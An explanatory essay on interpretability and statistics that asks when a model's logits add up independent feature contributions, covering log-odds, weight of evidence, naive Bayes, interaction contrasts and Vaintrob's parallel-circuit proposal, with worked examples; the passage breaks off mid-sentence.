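# Adding feature contributions to a model's logits: when a model treats its features as independent, and what to do when it does not

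## Features, logits and the proposal that their evidence adds

A neural network that sorts emails or predicts the next word of a text ends its computation with a raw score for each possible outcome. Researchers in interpretability, the study of how such networks work inside, often explain a score as a sum. In a spam filter, for example, a misspelled bank name adds one amount to the score for "spam" and a link to an unknown website adds another, and neither amount depends on the other. These explanations are easy to read, but they assume that the network treats the properties it detects as separate pieces of evidence, even when those properties tend to occur together in the data.

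A feature usually means a property of the input that the model represents internally, such as "the text is in French". The word has no settled meaning, as Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024) acknowledge in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, where they use the common description, a human-interpretable property of the input. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) define a feature as a geometric structure among a model's activations (the numbers it computes on the way to an answer) that predicts a concept and is causally relevant to it. Others use the word for single neurons or for the nodes of a circuit, a subnetwork that carries out some task. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) attributes these differences to real disagreement about the right level of analysis.

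Some of the confusion arises only because "feature" has two senses. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025) separates the content of a feature, such as French, from its vehicle, the pattern of activity that carries the content. The content is the useful sense for a question about evidence, because "the text is in French" can count in favour of an outcome, whereas a direction in activation space cannot until somebody has worked out what it represents.

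### Logits and log-odds

The raw score for an outcome is its logit. A function called softmax turns logits into probabilities by raising *e* to the power of each logit and dividing each result by the total:

p(i) = exp(z(i)) / [exp(z(1)) + exp(z(2)) + … ]

where z(i) is the logit of outcome i. Suppose three words have logits 2, 1 and 0. The exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1, which total 11.11, and the probabilities come out at 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09.

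Now add 5 to all three logits. Nothing happens, because every exponential grows by the same factor and the factor cancels in the division. As Ferrando and colleagues note, logits therefore have no absolute scale. A part of the network that raises every logit by 5 has no effect on the prediction, however large its "contribution" looks on paper. What does affect the prediction is the difference between two logits, which equals the natural logarithm of the ratio of the two probabilities:

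z(A) − z(B) = ln [ p(A) / p(B) ]

When A and B are the only outcomes, this difference is the log-odds of A, which is the natural logarithm of A's odds (the probability of A divided by the probability of B).

| Probability | Odds | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1 : 99 | −4.60 |
| 0.10 | 1 : 9 | −2.20 |
| 0.50 | 1 : 1 | 0 |
| 0.67 | 2 : 1 | 0.69 |
| 0.90 | 9 : 1 | 2.20 |
| 0.99 | 99 : 1 | 4.60 |
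| 0.999 | 999 : 1 | 6.91 |

Adding to the log-odds multiplies the odds. Adding 0.69, for example, doubles the odds whatever their starting value. The change in probability, however, depends on the starting probability. Adding 2.20 to the log-odds raises a probability of 50% to 90%, but raises one of 90% only to just under 99%. A feature that contributes a constant amount in logits will therefore seem to matter more on some inputs than on others when its effect is measured in probabilities, so a test of whether contributions add has to use the logit scale.

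When the vocabulary holds more than two words, a word's log-odds against all its rivals together differ from its logit lead over any one of them. In the example above, the first word's logit is exactly 1 higher than the second's, but its log-odds against *both* rivals together are only 0.69, and that figure would change if the third word's logit changed. Researchers therefore often choose two candidate answers and study the logit difference between them.

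### How a transformer produces its logits, and how researchers look inside

Most current language models are transformers, stacks of layers in which attention blocks move information between positions in the text and feed-forward blocks transform it at each position. Through the whole stack runs a vector called the residual stream. It begins as the embedding of a token, a list of numbers that stands for a word or a piece of one. Each block computes something from the current state of the stream and adds the result back in. After the last layer the model multiplies the stream by a fixed matrix, the unembedding matrix, which has one column for each token in the vocabulary, and the products are the logits. Multiplication by a matrix distributes over addition, so the logits are also a sum: the embedding's share plus a share for every block. *Layer-wise Target Propagation* (2026) describes this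 as the property that lets researchers read off what any one module contributes. (Transformers also rescale the stream before they use it, by a factor that depends on the whole stream, so the shares add exactly only once that factor is held fixed for the input in question.)

Evidence from different features in a transformer need not add, even though the logit is a sum of contributions from the model's components. Each component computes a nonlinear function of the earlier components' outputs. For example, a feed-forward block can respond to French and legal vocabulary together in a way that it responds to neither alone, and its contribution is still one term in the sum.

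To get from blocks to features, researchers often use a sparse autoencoder, or SAE. This is a separate small network that rewrites an activation vector h as

h ≈ b + z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + zₘdₘ

where b is a constant vector, each d is a direction from a learned dictionary, and each z is the strength of that direction on the current input. The dictionary has many more directions than h has dimensions. Training rewards accurate reconstruction and penalises the use of many directions at once, so nearly all the z's are zero on any given input. With the SAEs in *Language Defaults Before Content* (2026), hundreds of features are active out of a dictionary of 10,000 to 100,000. A person, or another model, then looks at the inputs on which a direction is most active and gives it a label.

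The result is an imperfect inventory of what the model represents. SAE features do not form a unique decomposition of a model's activity, as *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (2026) points out, so another dictionary might divide the same activations differently. Barez and colleagues describe a failure called absorption, in which a feature for "starts with S" does not activate on the word "short" because a more specific feature for that word has taken over part of its role. Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, a survey of 138 studies, warn that a feature can predict something well without being a variable that the model uses. The reconstruction is also inexact, so substituting it for h slightly changes the model's behaviour even before anyone edits a feature.

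Ablation is the more direct test of use. The researcher replaces a component's output, or a feature's strength, with some other value while the model runs, and measures how far the output moves. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) remarks on the likeness to standard methods in neuroscience. Much depends on the replacement value:

- Zero ablation puts in zero, which *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) calls arbitrary, since nothing guarantees that zero is a neutral state for the component.
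- Mean ablation puts in an average over a reference set. The experiments in *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024) take that average over 20,000 samples, separately for each position in the text.
- Resample ablation puts in the value that the component had on some other input.
- Optimal ablation puts in whichever constant does the least damage to the model's performance.

"The effect of removing French" therefore means the effect of replacing the French signal with something else, so two studies that choose different replacements can disagree without either being wrong. A small effect is also weaker evidence than it seems because, as Lamsiyah and colleagues observe, a redundant pathway can make up for the loss of a feature that the model normally uses.

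### Vaintrob's proposal

Dmitry Vaintrob set out the additive assumption in a post on LessWrong, a discussion forum where a good deal of informal work on AI appears. He starts from a yes-or-no classification task. The correct answer y depends on a long list of features a1, a2, a3, a4 and so on, and the full list may well fix the answer completely. But a model of limited size learns only a few of them, say the first three. The others then act as chance. Two emails can agree on a1, a2 and a3 and still have different correct answers because they differ in a4, which the model never learned to detect. A task with no randomness in it has turned, from the model's position, into a probabilistic one, and the best available output is the log-odds of the answer given the three learned features:

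f\*(a1, a2, a3) = ln [ P(y = 1 | a1, a2, a3) / P(y = 0 | a1, a2, a3) ]

Training pushes a model towards this target because cross-entropy, the standard loss for classification, is lowest on average when the predicted probabilities match the true ones. Vaintrob notes that a real model may not reach f\*, and may not be able to express it.

So far nothing makes f\* a sum. That is the next step. In many cases, Vaintrob suggests, the model computes three separate functions, each its best guess at the answer from one feature alone, in circuits that run in parallel. It then adds their logits:

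f(x) = f1(a1) + f2(a2) + f3(a3)

Sums of this kind are a far smaller family of functions than the one f\* comes from. If the three features are each either present or absent, f\* can take eight unrelated values, one for every combination, while a sum has four adjustable numbers, a constant and one contribution per feature. With ten features, f\* can take 1,024 values, while a sum has 11 adjustable numbers, few enough for a person to read.

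Vaintrob motivates adding feature contributions with the example of two forecasters whose information does not overlap, so one can add their log-odds (his formula leaves out a term for the base rate). He acknowledges that the features a model learns can have all kinds of correlations, but his central claim is that the model often treats them as independent anyway.

The post claims both that the model adds one term per feature and that each term is the full single-feature log-odds, the best guess from that feature alone. The first can be true without the second. Logistic regression fitted to correlated inputs, for example, adds one term per feature but adjusts the size of each term to allow for the overlap between features. Evidence that a model adds its terms is therefore not enough to show that each term is the full single-feature log-odds.

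Vaintrob compares this picture to the ideal gas of physics, a model in which molecules exert no forces on one another. Real molecules do, but physicists learn a great deal from the model and treat the forces as corrections to it. Vaintrob wants to use parallel circuits in the same way, as a minimal case that is simple enough to reason about and shares some behaviour with more complicated neural networks. For instance, he uses it to estimate how the loss falls as a network acquires more parallel circuits. The comparison is good up to a point, but physicists also know that the gas law fails at high density and low temperature, and roughly by how much. The post gives no similar estimate of when the parallel-circuit model fails for networks, or how large the error is.

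Vaintrob claims that the additive picture is "directionally true" of at least some circuits in many known cases, including small image classifiers and networks trained on modular addition. He also thinks it likely, on indirect evidence, that every nontrivial network has some aspect of it. But he writes that the picture is "not a theorem or even a 'soft law' of any sort", and that it breaks as soon as the model, or the way one thinks about its features, becomes at all complicated. A more sophisticated causal analysis is then needed. The post reports no new experiment, and the guess about every nontrivial network would be hard to refute, because it allows any amount of other behaviour alongside the addition.

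Whether a logit is a sum of feature contributions depends on which features one lists. Suppose a logit jumps only when an email both names a bank and asks for a password. The logit is not a sum of separate contributions from those two features, but it becomes a sum if an analyst adds a third feature, "names a bank and asks for a password". Any function of yes-or-no features can be written as a sum by adding features in this way, so the claim that a model adds is meaningful only once the list of features is fixed. If the dictionary is not unique, an analyst has plenty of room to choose the list afterwards so that the claim holds.

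Addition is not the only sensible way to combine log-odds. In *Logical Activation Functions*, Lowe, Earle and colleagues start from a common interpretation of neurons inside a network as logits, the log-odds that some feature is present. They derive the equivalents of AND, OR and XNOR on that scale for independent probabilities. If two independent conditions each have probability 0.9, each has log-odds of 2.20. The probability that both hold is 0.81, which is log-odds of 1.45, whereas adding the two logits gives 4.39. Addition pools two clues about one fact, so a network that has to determine whether two separate facts both hold must compute something else.

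### Correlation in the data, interaction in the model

When Vaintrob says that a model treats correlated features as independent, he means that the features occur together in the data more or less often than they would by chance, but don't interact in the function the model computes. Two features interact when the effect of one on the logit depends on the value of the other.

A language model choosing between "rue" and "street" as its next word might use two features, "the text is in French" and "the text mentions Paris". These are correlated, because French texts mention Paris more often than English ones do. In this example, the logit difference in favour of "rue" is −4 with neither feature, −3 with Paris alone, 3 with French alone and 4 with both. French adds 7 whether or not the text mentions Paris, and Paris adds 1 whether or not the text is French. The interaction contrast summarises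 this in one number: the logit difference with both features, minus the difference with only the first, minus the difference with only the second, plus the difference with neither. Here it is 4 − 3 + 3 − 4 = 0, so the model adds the two features' contributions even though the features are correlated.

Features can also be uncorrelated when their evidence doesn't add. For example, two fair coin tosses are uncorrelated, and neither result alone is evidence about whether the coins match. A model that has learned to say whether they match might give "match" a logit of 3 when the coins agree and −3 when they differ. The interaction contrast is then 3 + 3 + 3 + 3 = 12.

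A researcher can measure correlation by counting how often features occur together in a corpus, without running the model. Interaction requires four runs of the model, and its formula does not include how common each combination is. In practice, though, strong correlation makes interaction harder to measure. When features nearly always occur together, inputs that contain only one of them are scarce, and the researcher has to write such inputs by hand or produce them by ablation. Two of the four logits then come from situations that were rare or absent in training.

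## The conditions under which log-odds add

An interaction contrast of zero shows that a model adds the contributions of two features, but not that adding them gives the right answer. Bayes' rule gives the condition for that. In terms of odds, it reads:

P(y = 1 | a1, …, an) / P(y = 0 | a1, …, an) = [P(y = 1) / P(y = 0)] × [P(a1, …, an | y = 1) / P(a1, …, an | y = 0)]

The first factor on the right is the prior odds, which depend only on how common the outcome is overall. The second compares how often this exact combination of features occurs under each outcome.

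With many features the second factor is hard to estimate, because most combinations almost never occur. It becomes much simpler if the features are independent given the outcome, so that anyone who knows the outcome learns nothing about one feature from another. The probability of the combination is then a product:

P(a1, …, an | y) = P(a1 | y) × … × P(an | y)

Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum. Write L0 for the prior log-odds and w1 for ln [P(a1 | y = 1) / P(a1 | y = 0)], with w2, w3 and so on for the other features. The log-odds given all the features are then

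L = L0 + w1 + … + wn

The same rule applied to one feature gives the single-feature log-odds, L1 = L0 + w1, so w1 = L1 − L0. Substituting this for every feature gives

L = L1 + … + Ln − (n − 1) × L0

The log-odds given any single feature already include the prior log-odds, so adding them up over n features counts the prior n times. The last term subtracts the n − 1 extra copies.

Suppose that 10% of patients have a disease and that two tests for it are independent given whether a patient has it. Both tests come back positive, and either result alone would put the probability at 50%. The prior log-odds are −2.20 and the single-feature log-odds are 0, so each result adds 2.20, which multiplies the odds by nine. Together they give −2.20 + 2.20 + 2.20 = 2.20, a probability of 90%. Simply adding the two single-feature log-odds gives 0 + 0 = 0, or 50%.

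*The Surprising Benefits of Base Rate Neglect in Robust Aggregation* gives the same rule in probabilities. For a prior μ and two forecasts p and q, *The Surprising Benefits of Base Rate Neglect in Robust Aggregation* (2024) derives

(pq/μ) / [pq/μ + (1 − p)(1 − q)/(1 − μ)]

With a prior of μ = 0.1 and both forecasts at 0.5, the combined forecast is 2.5 / (2.5 + 0.28) = 0.9. With μ = 0.9 and the same forecasts, it is 0.1. The forecasts alone therefore do not determine the combined forecast. *Robust Forecast Aggregation* (2017) uses this ambiguity to construct a hard case for rules that combine forecasts, in which two forecasts of 0.5 could have come from a prior of x or of 1 − x.

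Vaintrob's formula for two forecasters adds their log-odds, which is right only when the prior odds are even. He extends it to n independent forecasters who each give odds of 2 to 1, and concludes that the combined odds are 2^n to 1, or 1,024 to 1 for ten forecasters. But if two-thirds of such events happen anyway, and the forecasters know nothing beyond that, the correct odds are still 2 to 1.

The error from counting the prior more than once is larger for rare outcomes. A word that makes up one in 10,000 words of text has prior log-odds of about −9.2. With five features, a plain sum of single-feature log-odds counts this prior five times instead of once, so the total is 36.8 too low. A trained network can avoid the error by learning a constant that offsets it. The correction matters mostly to researchers who compare a feature's contribution with its single-feature log-odds, because they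 must first subtract the prior from those log-odds.

Not knowing the prior adds much less error than not knowing how the sources depend on each other. In *Prior-Agnostic Robust Forecast Aggregation*, Chen, Peng and Tang (2026) study rules that use only two experts' forecasts. They measure a rule's regret, which is how much its expected squared error exceeds that of someone with full knowledge of the situation. When the experts' signals are independent given the outcome, a simple rule that pools log-odds keeps regret below 0.0226 in the worst case. When the signals may depend on each other in any way, no rule can guarantee a regret below 0.25, and always forecasting 50%, regardless of the experts' forecasts, is enough to guarantee 0.25.

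### Weight of evidence

Statisticians call w the weight of evidence, and it was in practical use long before neural networks. Turing (2015), in *The Applications of Probability to Cryptography*, a paper from the Second World War that appeared only after its declassification, explains the method with a man who may have died of heart failure. One man in five does, so the prior odds are 1 to 4. Turing then supplies three pieces of evidence, with statistics that he made up:

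| Evidence | Frequency if heart failure | Frequency if another cause | Weight in decibans |
|---|---|---|---|
| He died in bed | 2/3 | 1/4 | 4.3 |
| His father died of heart failure | 2/5 | 1/6 | 3.8 |
| His bedroom was on the ground floor | 1/2 | 1/20 | 10.0 |

A deciban, Turing's unit, is ten times the base-10 logarithm of the ratio between the two frequencies. The weights total 18.1 decibans. Turing adds the prior of −6 decibans once and gets 12.1, or about 16 to 1 in favour of heart failure. If he had added the three single-feature log-odds (−1.7, −2.2 and 4.0), he would have got 0.1 decibans, or almost even odds.

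Turing also stated the condition in full. The pieces of evidence must be independent both among men who died of heart failure and among men who did not. When he applied the method to ciphers, he treated the letters in a column of cipher text as independent evidence about the key and remarked that this was "not quite correct, but is a useful approximation".

In *Weight of Evidence*, the statistician I. J. Good gives as the basic property that initial log-odds plus weight of evidence equal final log-odds. He derives the logarithm from a few requirements. The weight should depend only on how probable the evidence is under the hypothesis and under its negation, and the final probability should depend only on the weight and the initial probability. These two requirements make the weight a function of the ratio of the evidence's two probabilities. If weights must also add, the function must be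 a logarithm, up to a choice of unit. *Bayes, E-values and Testing* (2026) cites this uniqueness result for independent observations. The result concerns the *change* in the log-odds, whereas Vaintrob attributes the additive property to the log-odds themselves.

The plain sum does have a precedent. Good reports that Harold Jeffreys, who published the underlying formula with Dorothy Wrinch in 1921, later always assumed even prior odds, in which case the weight of evidence equals the final log-odds. The idea of adding logarithms is older. *On the Peirce's "balancing reasons rule" failure* (2010) traces it to the philosopher C. S. Peirce's 1878 rule for combining independent arguments.

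Good also gives a version that needs no independence. For any two pieces of evidence, as Good (2003), in *The Accumulation of Imprecise Weights of Evidence*, writes it,

W(H : E1 and E2) = W(H : E1) + W(H : E2 | E1)

Here W(H : E2 | E1) is the weight of E2 for somebody who already knows E1. If E2 merely repeats E1, that weight is zero. *Weight of Evidence as a Basis for Human-Oriented Explanations* (2019), which proposes explaining predictions in these terms, extends the formula to a chain of n pieces of evidence, each conditional on those before it. The chain gives the right total however the pieces depend on each other. But it isn't an additive logit model, because a term can depend on several features, and the credit each feature gets can change with the order of the features. Each feature has a weight of its own only if the features are independent both given the hypothesis and given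 its negation, since the conditioning then drops out.

### Three claims about a sum

People who call a model's evidence "independent" may mean any of three things:

- **Independence given the outcome.** Among cases with the same outcome, the features occur together exactly as often as chance would predict. This is a fact about the data.
- **Full contributions.** The logit is the prior log-odds plus the full weight of evidence of each feature, the w of Bayes' rule.
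- **Additivity.** The logit is a constant plus one term per feature, and the terms can be anything.

For the correct log-odds, independence given the outcome implies full contributions, and full contributions imply additivity. Neither implication runs backwards. To see why, compare the actual frequency of a combination with the frequency that independence would predict. For two features, *The Mysterious Optimality of Naive Bayes* defines a ratio of this kind for each outcome:

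g(a1, a2 | y) = P(a1, a2 | y) / [P(a1 | y) × P(a2 | y)]

Putting it into Bayes' rule gives the correct log-odds with no assumption about dependence:

f\*(a1, a2) = L0 + w1 + w2 + ln [g(a1, a2 | y = 1) / g(a1, a2 | y = 0)]

If the features are independent given the outcome, both g's equal 1 and the last term is zero. The term is also zero if the g's equal each other but not 1. Suppose two critics attend the same screening of a film, and each reports a score and the screening date. The shared date makes their reports dependent. But if the date is unrelated to the scores and to the film's success, and the scores are independent given whether the film succeeds, the critics' full weights of evidence still add exactly. With two yes-or-no features, however, if either carries any evidence by itself, the full weights are right for every combination only when the features are independent given the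 outcome.

Additivity asks for less. The last term may be different from zero as long as it is itself a sum of one-feature terms, because it then only changes the size of the contributions. Here is an invented mailbox in which half of the emails are spam:

| The email contains | Share of spam | Share of other email | Correct log-odds | Sum of full contributions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A misspelled bank name and an unknown link | 60% | 10% | 1.79 | 2.20 |
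| The bank name only | 15% | 15% | 0 | 0 |
| The link only | 15% | 15% | 0 | 0 |
| Neither | 10% | 60% | −1.79 | −2.20 |

The features are not independent given the outcome. Each occurs in 75% of spam, so if they were independent, both would appear in 56% of spam, but both appear in 60%. Yet the interaction contrast of the correct log-odds is 1.79 − 0 − 0 − 1.79 = 0. The correct model starts with a constant of −1.79 and adds 1.79 for each feature present. A model that added the full weights of evidence would also have a contrast of zero, but it would give an email with both features a 90% probability of being spam, when the correct probability is 86%.

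The sum works here because the dependence between the features is the same in spam as in other email. The measure of dependence that matters is the odds ratio: the frequency of both features times the frequency of neither, divided by the product of the frequencies of each alone. In spam it is (0.60 × 0.10) / (0.15 × 0.15) = 2.67, and in other email it is (0.10 × 0.60) / (0.15 × 0.15), the same number. By Bayes' rule, f\* is the prior log-odds plus ln P(a1, a2 | y = 1) minus ln P(a1, a2 | y = 0). Taking the interaction contrast of each part removes the prior and leaves

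interaction contrast of f\* = ln (odds ratio when y = 1) − ln (odds ratio when y = 0)

The contrast is therefore zero exactly when the two odds ratios are equal, however far they are from 1. With more features, the condition is that one can write the frequencies as

P(a1, …, an | y) = D(a1, …, an) × q1(a1, y) × … × qn(an, y)

where D, which holds all the dependence between the features, is the same for every outcome. Comparing any two outcomes then cancels D and leaves one factor per feature.

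Measurements on a continuous scale can meet the same condition. *Tell Me Why* (2025) considers signals with a bell-shaped (Gaussian) distribution whose averages are μ under one outcome and −μ under the other, with the same covariance matrix Σ under both. The logarithm of a Gaussian density contains products of pairs of signals, and those products would be interactions. But their coefficients depend only on Σ, so they cancel when one density is divided by the other, and the correct log-odds are

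L0 + 2μᵀΣ⁻¹Λ

where Λ is the list of signals. This is a constant plus one term per signal, even when the signals are strongly correlated given the outcome. The correlation does change the size of the terms. If n signals are equally informative and every pair has correlation ρ, each should count for 1 / (1 + (n − 1)ρ) of its full weight of evidence. For two signals with a correlation of 0.5, that is two-thirds. If the covariance differs between the outcomes, the products generally survive and the signals interact.

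Statistics has a standard model for each kind of sum. Naive Bayes adds every feature's full weight of evidence, even when the features are not independent given the outcome. Its probabilities can then be poor, but it often picks the right class. *Naive Bayes Classification for Subset Selection* (2017) credits Zhang with showing in 2004 that its success depends on how the dependences are distributed among the features, not just on whether they exist. An additive logistic model accounts for overlap between features, as logistic regression does, but fits a curve for each variable. In *Additive Logistic Models as Interpretable Likelihood-Ratio Scores for AUC-Based Classification*, Chang (2026) recommends such models for medical research because each curve shows how one variable changes the log-odds, but notes that they may miss interactions, among other things.

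### Why independence in the data is the wrong check

Evidence from several features should add when the features are independent given the outcome. Correlation across the whole dataset does not test this, because features can be correlated overall but independent given the outcome, or the reverse.

In a mailbox like the one above, but with the two features independent given the outcome, each feature still occurs in 75% of spam and 25% of other email. They occur together in 56% of spam and 6% of other email, or 31% of all emails. Since each occurs in half of all emails, they would occur together in 25% if they were independent across all emails. They are correlated only because both are more common in spam, so adding their full contributions is exactly right.

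If two features each carry evidence about a yes-or-no outcome and are independent in the data as a whole, they cannot also be independent given the outcome. If they were, they would be correlated overall, positively if they favoured the same outcome, as in the mailbox example, and negatively if they favoured opposite outcomes.

Independence in the data does not imply full contributions or additivity either. For example, two fair coin tosses are independent, but their evidence about whether the coins match does not add, because one toss alone gives no evidence and both together determine the answer.

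### What a softmax model treats as independent

These conditions concern the correct log-odds. *Compositional Structures in Neural Embeddings and Interaction Decompositions* (Trager, Achille and colleagues, 2024) shows, for any model that ends in a softmax, exactly what the trained network's own logits imply.

Such a model turns an input x into a vector u(x), the input embedding, and has a vector v(y), the output embedding, for each possible outcome. In a language model, u(x) is the final vector for the text so far and v(y) is the unembedding column for a candidate token. The logit of y is the dot product of the two vectors, so the logarithm of the probability ratio of two outcomes is

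ln [P(y | x) / P(y′ | x)] = u(x) · (v(y) − v(y′))

For an input with several variables, x = (x1, …, xm), Trager and colleagues split u(x) into interaction components: a constant vector, one component for each variable, one for each pair, one for each triple and so on. Each component depends only on its own variables and averages to zero over each of them, which makes the split unique.

Their smallest example is the square of woman, man, queen and king, with the two variables gender and royalty. Writing each word for its embedding, the embedding of "woman" is the sum of four components:

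- the average of all four: (woman + man + queen + king) / 4
- the gender component: (woman − man + queen − king) / 4
- the royalty component: (woman + man − queen − king) / 4
- the interaction component: (woman − man − queen + king) / 4

The interaction component is zero exactly when woman − man = queen − king. The step from male to female is then the same for commoners and royals, and the four points form a parallelogram. The component is an interaction contrast divided by four, computed on vectors instead of logits.

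The theorem follows from the logit difference between two outcomes, which is the dot product of v(y) − v(y′) with the sum of all the components. If every component that involves two or more variables is orthogonal to v(y) − v(y′) (has a dot product of zero with it), only the constant and the single-variable terms remain. The probability ratio is then a constant times one factor per variable. Conversely, if the ratio has this form, those dot products must be zero, because the split into components is unique.

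For example, suppose the embeddings are man (0, 0), woman (2, 0), king (0, 3) and queen (2, 4). These do not form a parallelogram, and the interaction component of "woman" is (0, −0.25). If the output embeddings of "she" and "he" differ by (1, 0), the logit difference is 0 for man and king and 2 for woman and queen, so gender and royalty don't interact. If those of "throne" and "house" differ by (0, 1), the logit difference is 0 for man and woman, 3 for king and 4 for queen, so they do interact. Even with the same model and inputs, whether the contributions add depends on which outcomes are compared, so an explanation that relies on a sum has to specify them.

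The full theorem also covers cases where the contributions of two variables add whenever a third is fixed, but the size of each contribution depends on the third. For example, two clues about a word's meaning might add in both French and English texts, but with different weights in each language.

*Linear Spaces of Meanings* (Trager, Perera and colleagues, 2023) proves the special case with no interaction components for models such as CLIP, which match images with captions. Here the variables are parts of a caption, such as an adjective and an object. If the image embeddings span the whole space, the caption embeddings are sums of one vector per part if and only if the parts are independent given any image. Real captions meet this condition only approximately ("green house" also has a meaning of its own), but the approximation can be good enough to use. On a dataset of objects in various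 states, replacing 28,175 vectors for pairs with sums of 360 vectors for single words raised accuracy on pairs from 7.7% to 11.5%. On a dataset of shoes, the same method lowered accuracy from 12.4% to 10.8%. Even without exact additivity, the approximation picks the same caption as the original embeddings if the most likely adjective for an image is the same whichever object one assumes, and the most likely object is the same whichever adjective one assumes.

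In a small test of how training affects additivity, Trager and colleagues (2024) trained a transformer with 2.7 million parameters to predict a number from 1 to 10 from two other such numbers. When the two inputs were independent given the answer, the trained embeddings were close to additive, as the theorem predicts. However, they were already roughly additive before training, because each variable was a separate token. When the researchers scrambled the pairs so that the variables no longer matched the tokens, the embeddings were not additive at first but became so during training. When the inputs were not independent given the answer, the initial additivity disappeared during training.

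The last result counts against a broad reading of Vaintrob's proposal, since this network did not keep treating its inputs as independent when they were not. But it had only 100 possible inputs to learn, far fewer than a model of natural language, so it had no need to save capacity. Trager and colleagues also point out that their theory describes only the embeddings just before the softmax, not the intermediate layers where researchers usually look for features.

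The theorem defines precisely what it means for a model to treat features as independent. The features must be independent under the model's own distribution rather than the data's. In the 2023 paper, this is the joint distribution of captions and images that the embeddings define. In the 2024 paper, a model treats two input variables as independent given the outcome if *some* distribution of inputs, combined with the model's own predictions, would make them so, even if the real inputs follow a different distribution.

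For the correct spam model in the table, one such distribution is an imaginary mailbox in which 67% of emails are spam and each feature occurs in 86% of spam and 50% of other email, independently given the outcome. Applying Bayes' rule to this mailbox gives exactly the log-odds in the table. By this definition, the model treats the features as independent. They are not independent in the real mailbox, but treating them this way causes no error. The definition is therefore equivalent to additivity, and it does not specify whether the model gives each feature its full contribution.

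## What is lost when features share evidence or interact

When features share evidence, adding their full weights of evidence counts some of that evidence more than once. When they interact, no sum of one-feature terms gives the correct log-odds. Changing the size of the terms often fixes double counting, but interaction requires a new feature or a different kind of model.

### Shared evidence

Suppose an outcome has even prior odds, and each of two detectors fires with probability 0.8 if the outcome is true and 0.2 if it is false. Half the time the second detector copies the first one's reading, and otherwise it takes its own. Firing has a weight of evidence of ln(0.8/0.2) = 1.39, and not firing has a weight of −1.39. When both detectors fire, adding their full weights gives log odds of 2.77, which is odds of 16 to 1, or a probability of 94%.

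The correct odds are lower. If the outcome is true, both detectors fire with probability 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.8² = 0.72. If it is false, both fire with probability 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.2² = 0.12. The odds are therefore 6 to 1, a probability of about 86%.

| Readings | Probability if true | Probability if false | Correct log-odds | Sum of full weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both fire | 0.72 | 0.12 | 1.79 | 2.77 |
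| Only the first fires | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0 | 0 |
| Only the second fires | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0 | 0 |
| Neither fires | 0.12 | 0.72 | −1.79 | −2.77 |

As in the mailbox example, the interaction contrast of the correct log-odds is zero, so the correct model is still exactly additive. It adds 0.90 for each detector that fires and subtracts 0.90 for each that does not. A model trained on both detectors can learn these smaller weights without an interaction term.

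Double counting makes the cross-entropy loss higher than it would be with the correct weights. Losses here are in nats, the unit that goes with natural logarithms. One detector alone gives an average loss of 0.500. Adding the second with the correct weights lowers the loss to 0.455, but adding it with full weights lowers it only to 0.495, so almost nine-tenths of the possible improvement is lost. The error grows with more copies. If ten detectors always gave the same reading, the full weights would produce odds of about a million to one when the correct odds were still 4 to 1. The average loss would be 2.77, four times that of a model that always answers 50%.

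The corrected weight no longer measures the evidence from one feature alone. A detector's weight of 0.90 depends on the other detector and on how often one copies the other, so it does not show that this detector is less reliable than one with a weight of 1.39. The weight is also wrong when the other detector is missing. If a researcher sets the second detector's contribution to zero and the first one fires, the model gives a probability of 71%, but the correct probability given the first detector alone is 80%.

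### Right answers from wrong probabilities

In this example, double counting never changes which outcome the model gives the higher probability. *On the Optimality of the Simple Bayesian Classifier under Zero-One Loss* (Domingos and Pazzani, 1997) shows that this is common with naive Bayes, which adds full weights of evidence. If the true probability of a class is 0.51 and naive Bayes gives 0.99, it still picks the more likely class, so a measure that counts only wrong classes does not penalize the overestimate.

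They also work out when double counting changes the decision. Suppose an example has an attribute A, an exact copy of A, and an independent attribute C, with even prior odds. A alone gives the class a probability of 70%, and C alone gives it 20%. The correct odds are (7/3) × (1/4) = 0.58 to 1, so the class is unlikely. Naive Bayes uses the factor 7/3 twice, gets 1.36 to 1 and chooses the class. The decision changes only when A and C point in opposite directions with roughly equal strength. If each of the two probabilities were equally likely to take any value from 0 to 1, the decision would be wrong in about 10% of cases.

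Domingos and Pazzani compared naive Bayes with three other learning methods of the time on 28 real datasets. It was more accurate than C4.5, a decision-tree learner, on 19 of them, and its average accuracy across all 28 was 79.1%, compared with 77.2% for C4.5. Many of the datasets had strongly dependent attributes, but the average dependence in a dataset explained at most 4% of the variation in naive Bayes's performance relative to any of the other three methods.

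Given these results, accuracy is a weak test of an additive explanation of a network. A sum of single-feature terms may pick the same answer as the network on nearly every input and still give the wrong logits and the wrong confidence.

Full weights can also give the wrong class when a different sum would give the right one. Domingos and Pazzani consider a rule that is true when at least 8 of 25 yes-or-no attributes are true. A sum can represent this rule, which only requires counting the true attributes and comparing the count with a threshold. But naive Bayes, trained on every possible example, wrongly accepts examples with 6 or 7 true attributes. In their preliminary tests of such rules with fewer than 18 attributes, adjusting the constant corrected all errors of this kind. On a real dataset about mushrooms, the same adjustment raised accuracy from 93.9% to 96.2%.

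*On Discriminative vs. Generative Classifiers* (Ng and Jordan, 2001) compares naive Bayes and logistic regression as two ways to fit the same linear formula for the log-odds. Naive Bayes estimates each weight separately, from how often the feature occurs under each outcome. Logistic regression chooses the constant and all the weights together so that the sum predicts well. With unlimited data, its error rate is no higher than that of naive Bayes, because it selects the best linear classifier and naive Bayes is one of the candidates.

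Naive Bayes can be more accurate than logistic regression when data is limited. Ng and Jordan show that, with n features, naive Bayes can get close to its own final error rate after a number of examples proportional to log n, provided that most of the features are informative and some technical conditions hold. Logistic regression may need a number proportional to n. On most of the 15 datasets they tested, naive Bayes did better at first, and logistic regression caught up or overtook it as the data grew. In the few exceptions, mainly very small datasets, the data ran out before logistic regression caught up.

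Training a network on cross-entropy is more like logistic regression than naive Bayes, because gradient descent adjusts all the terms together to reduce the error of their sum. So we would expect a well-trained network to shrink the contributions of features that share evidence. This counts against Vaintrob's claim that features contribute in full, but not against the claim that their contributions add.

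### How many independent sources correlated features are worth

In the Gaussian case described earlier, n equally informative signals with a correlation of ρ between every pair are together worth

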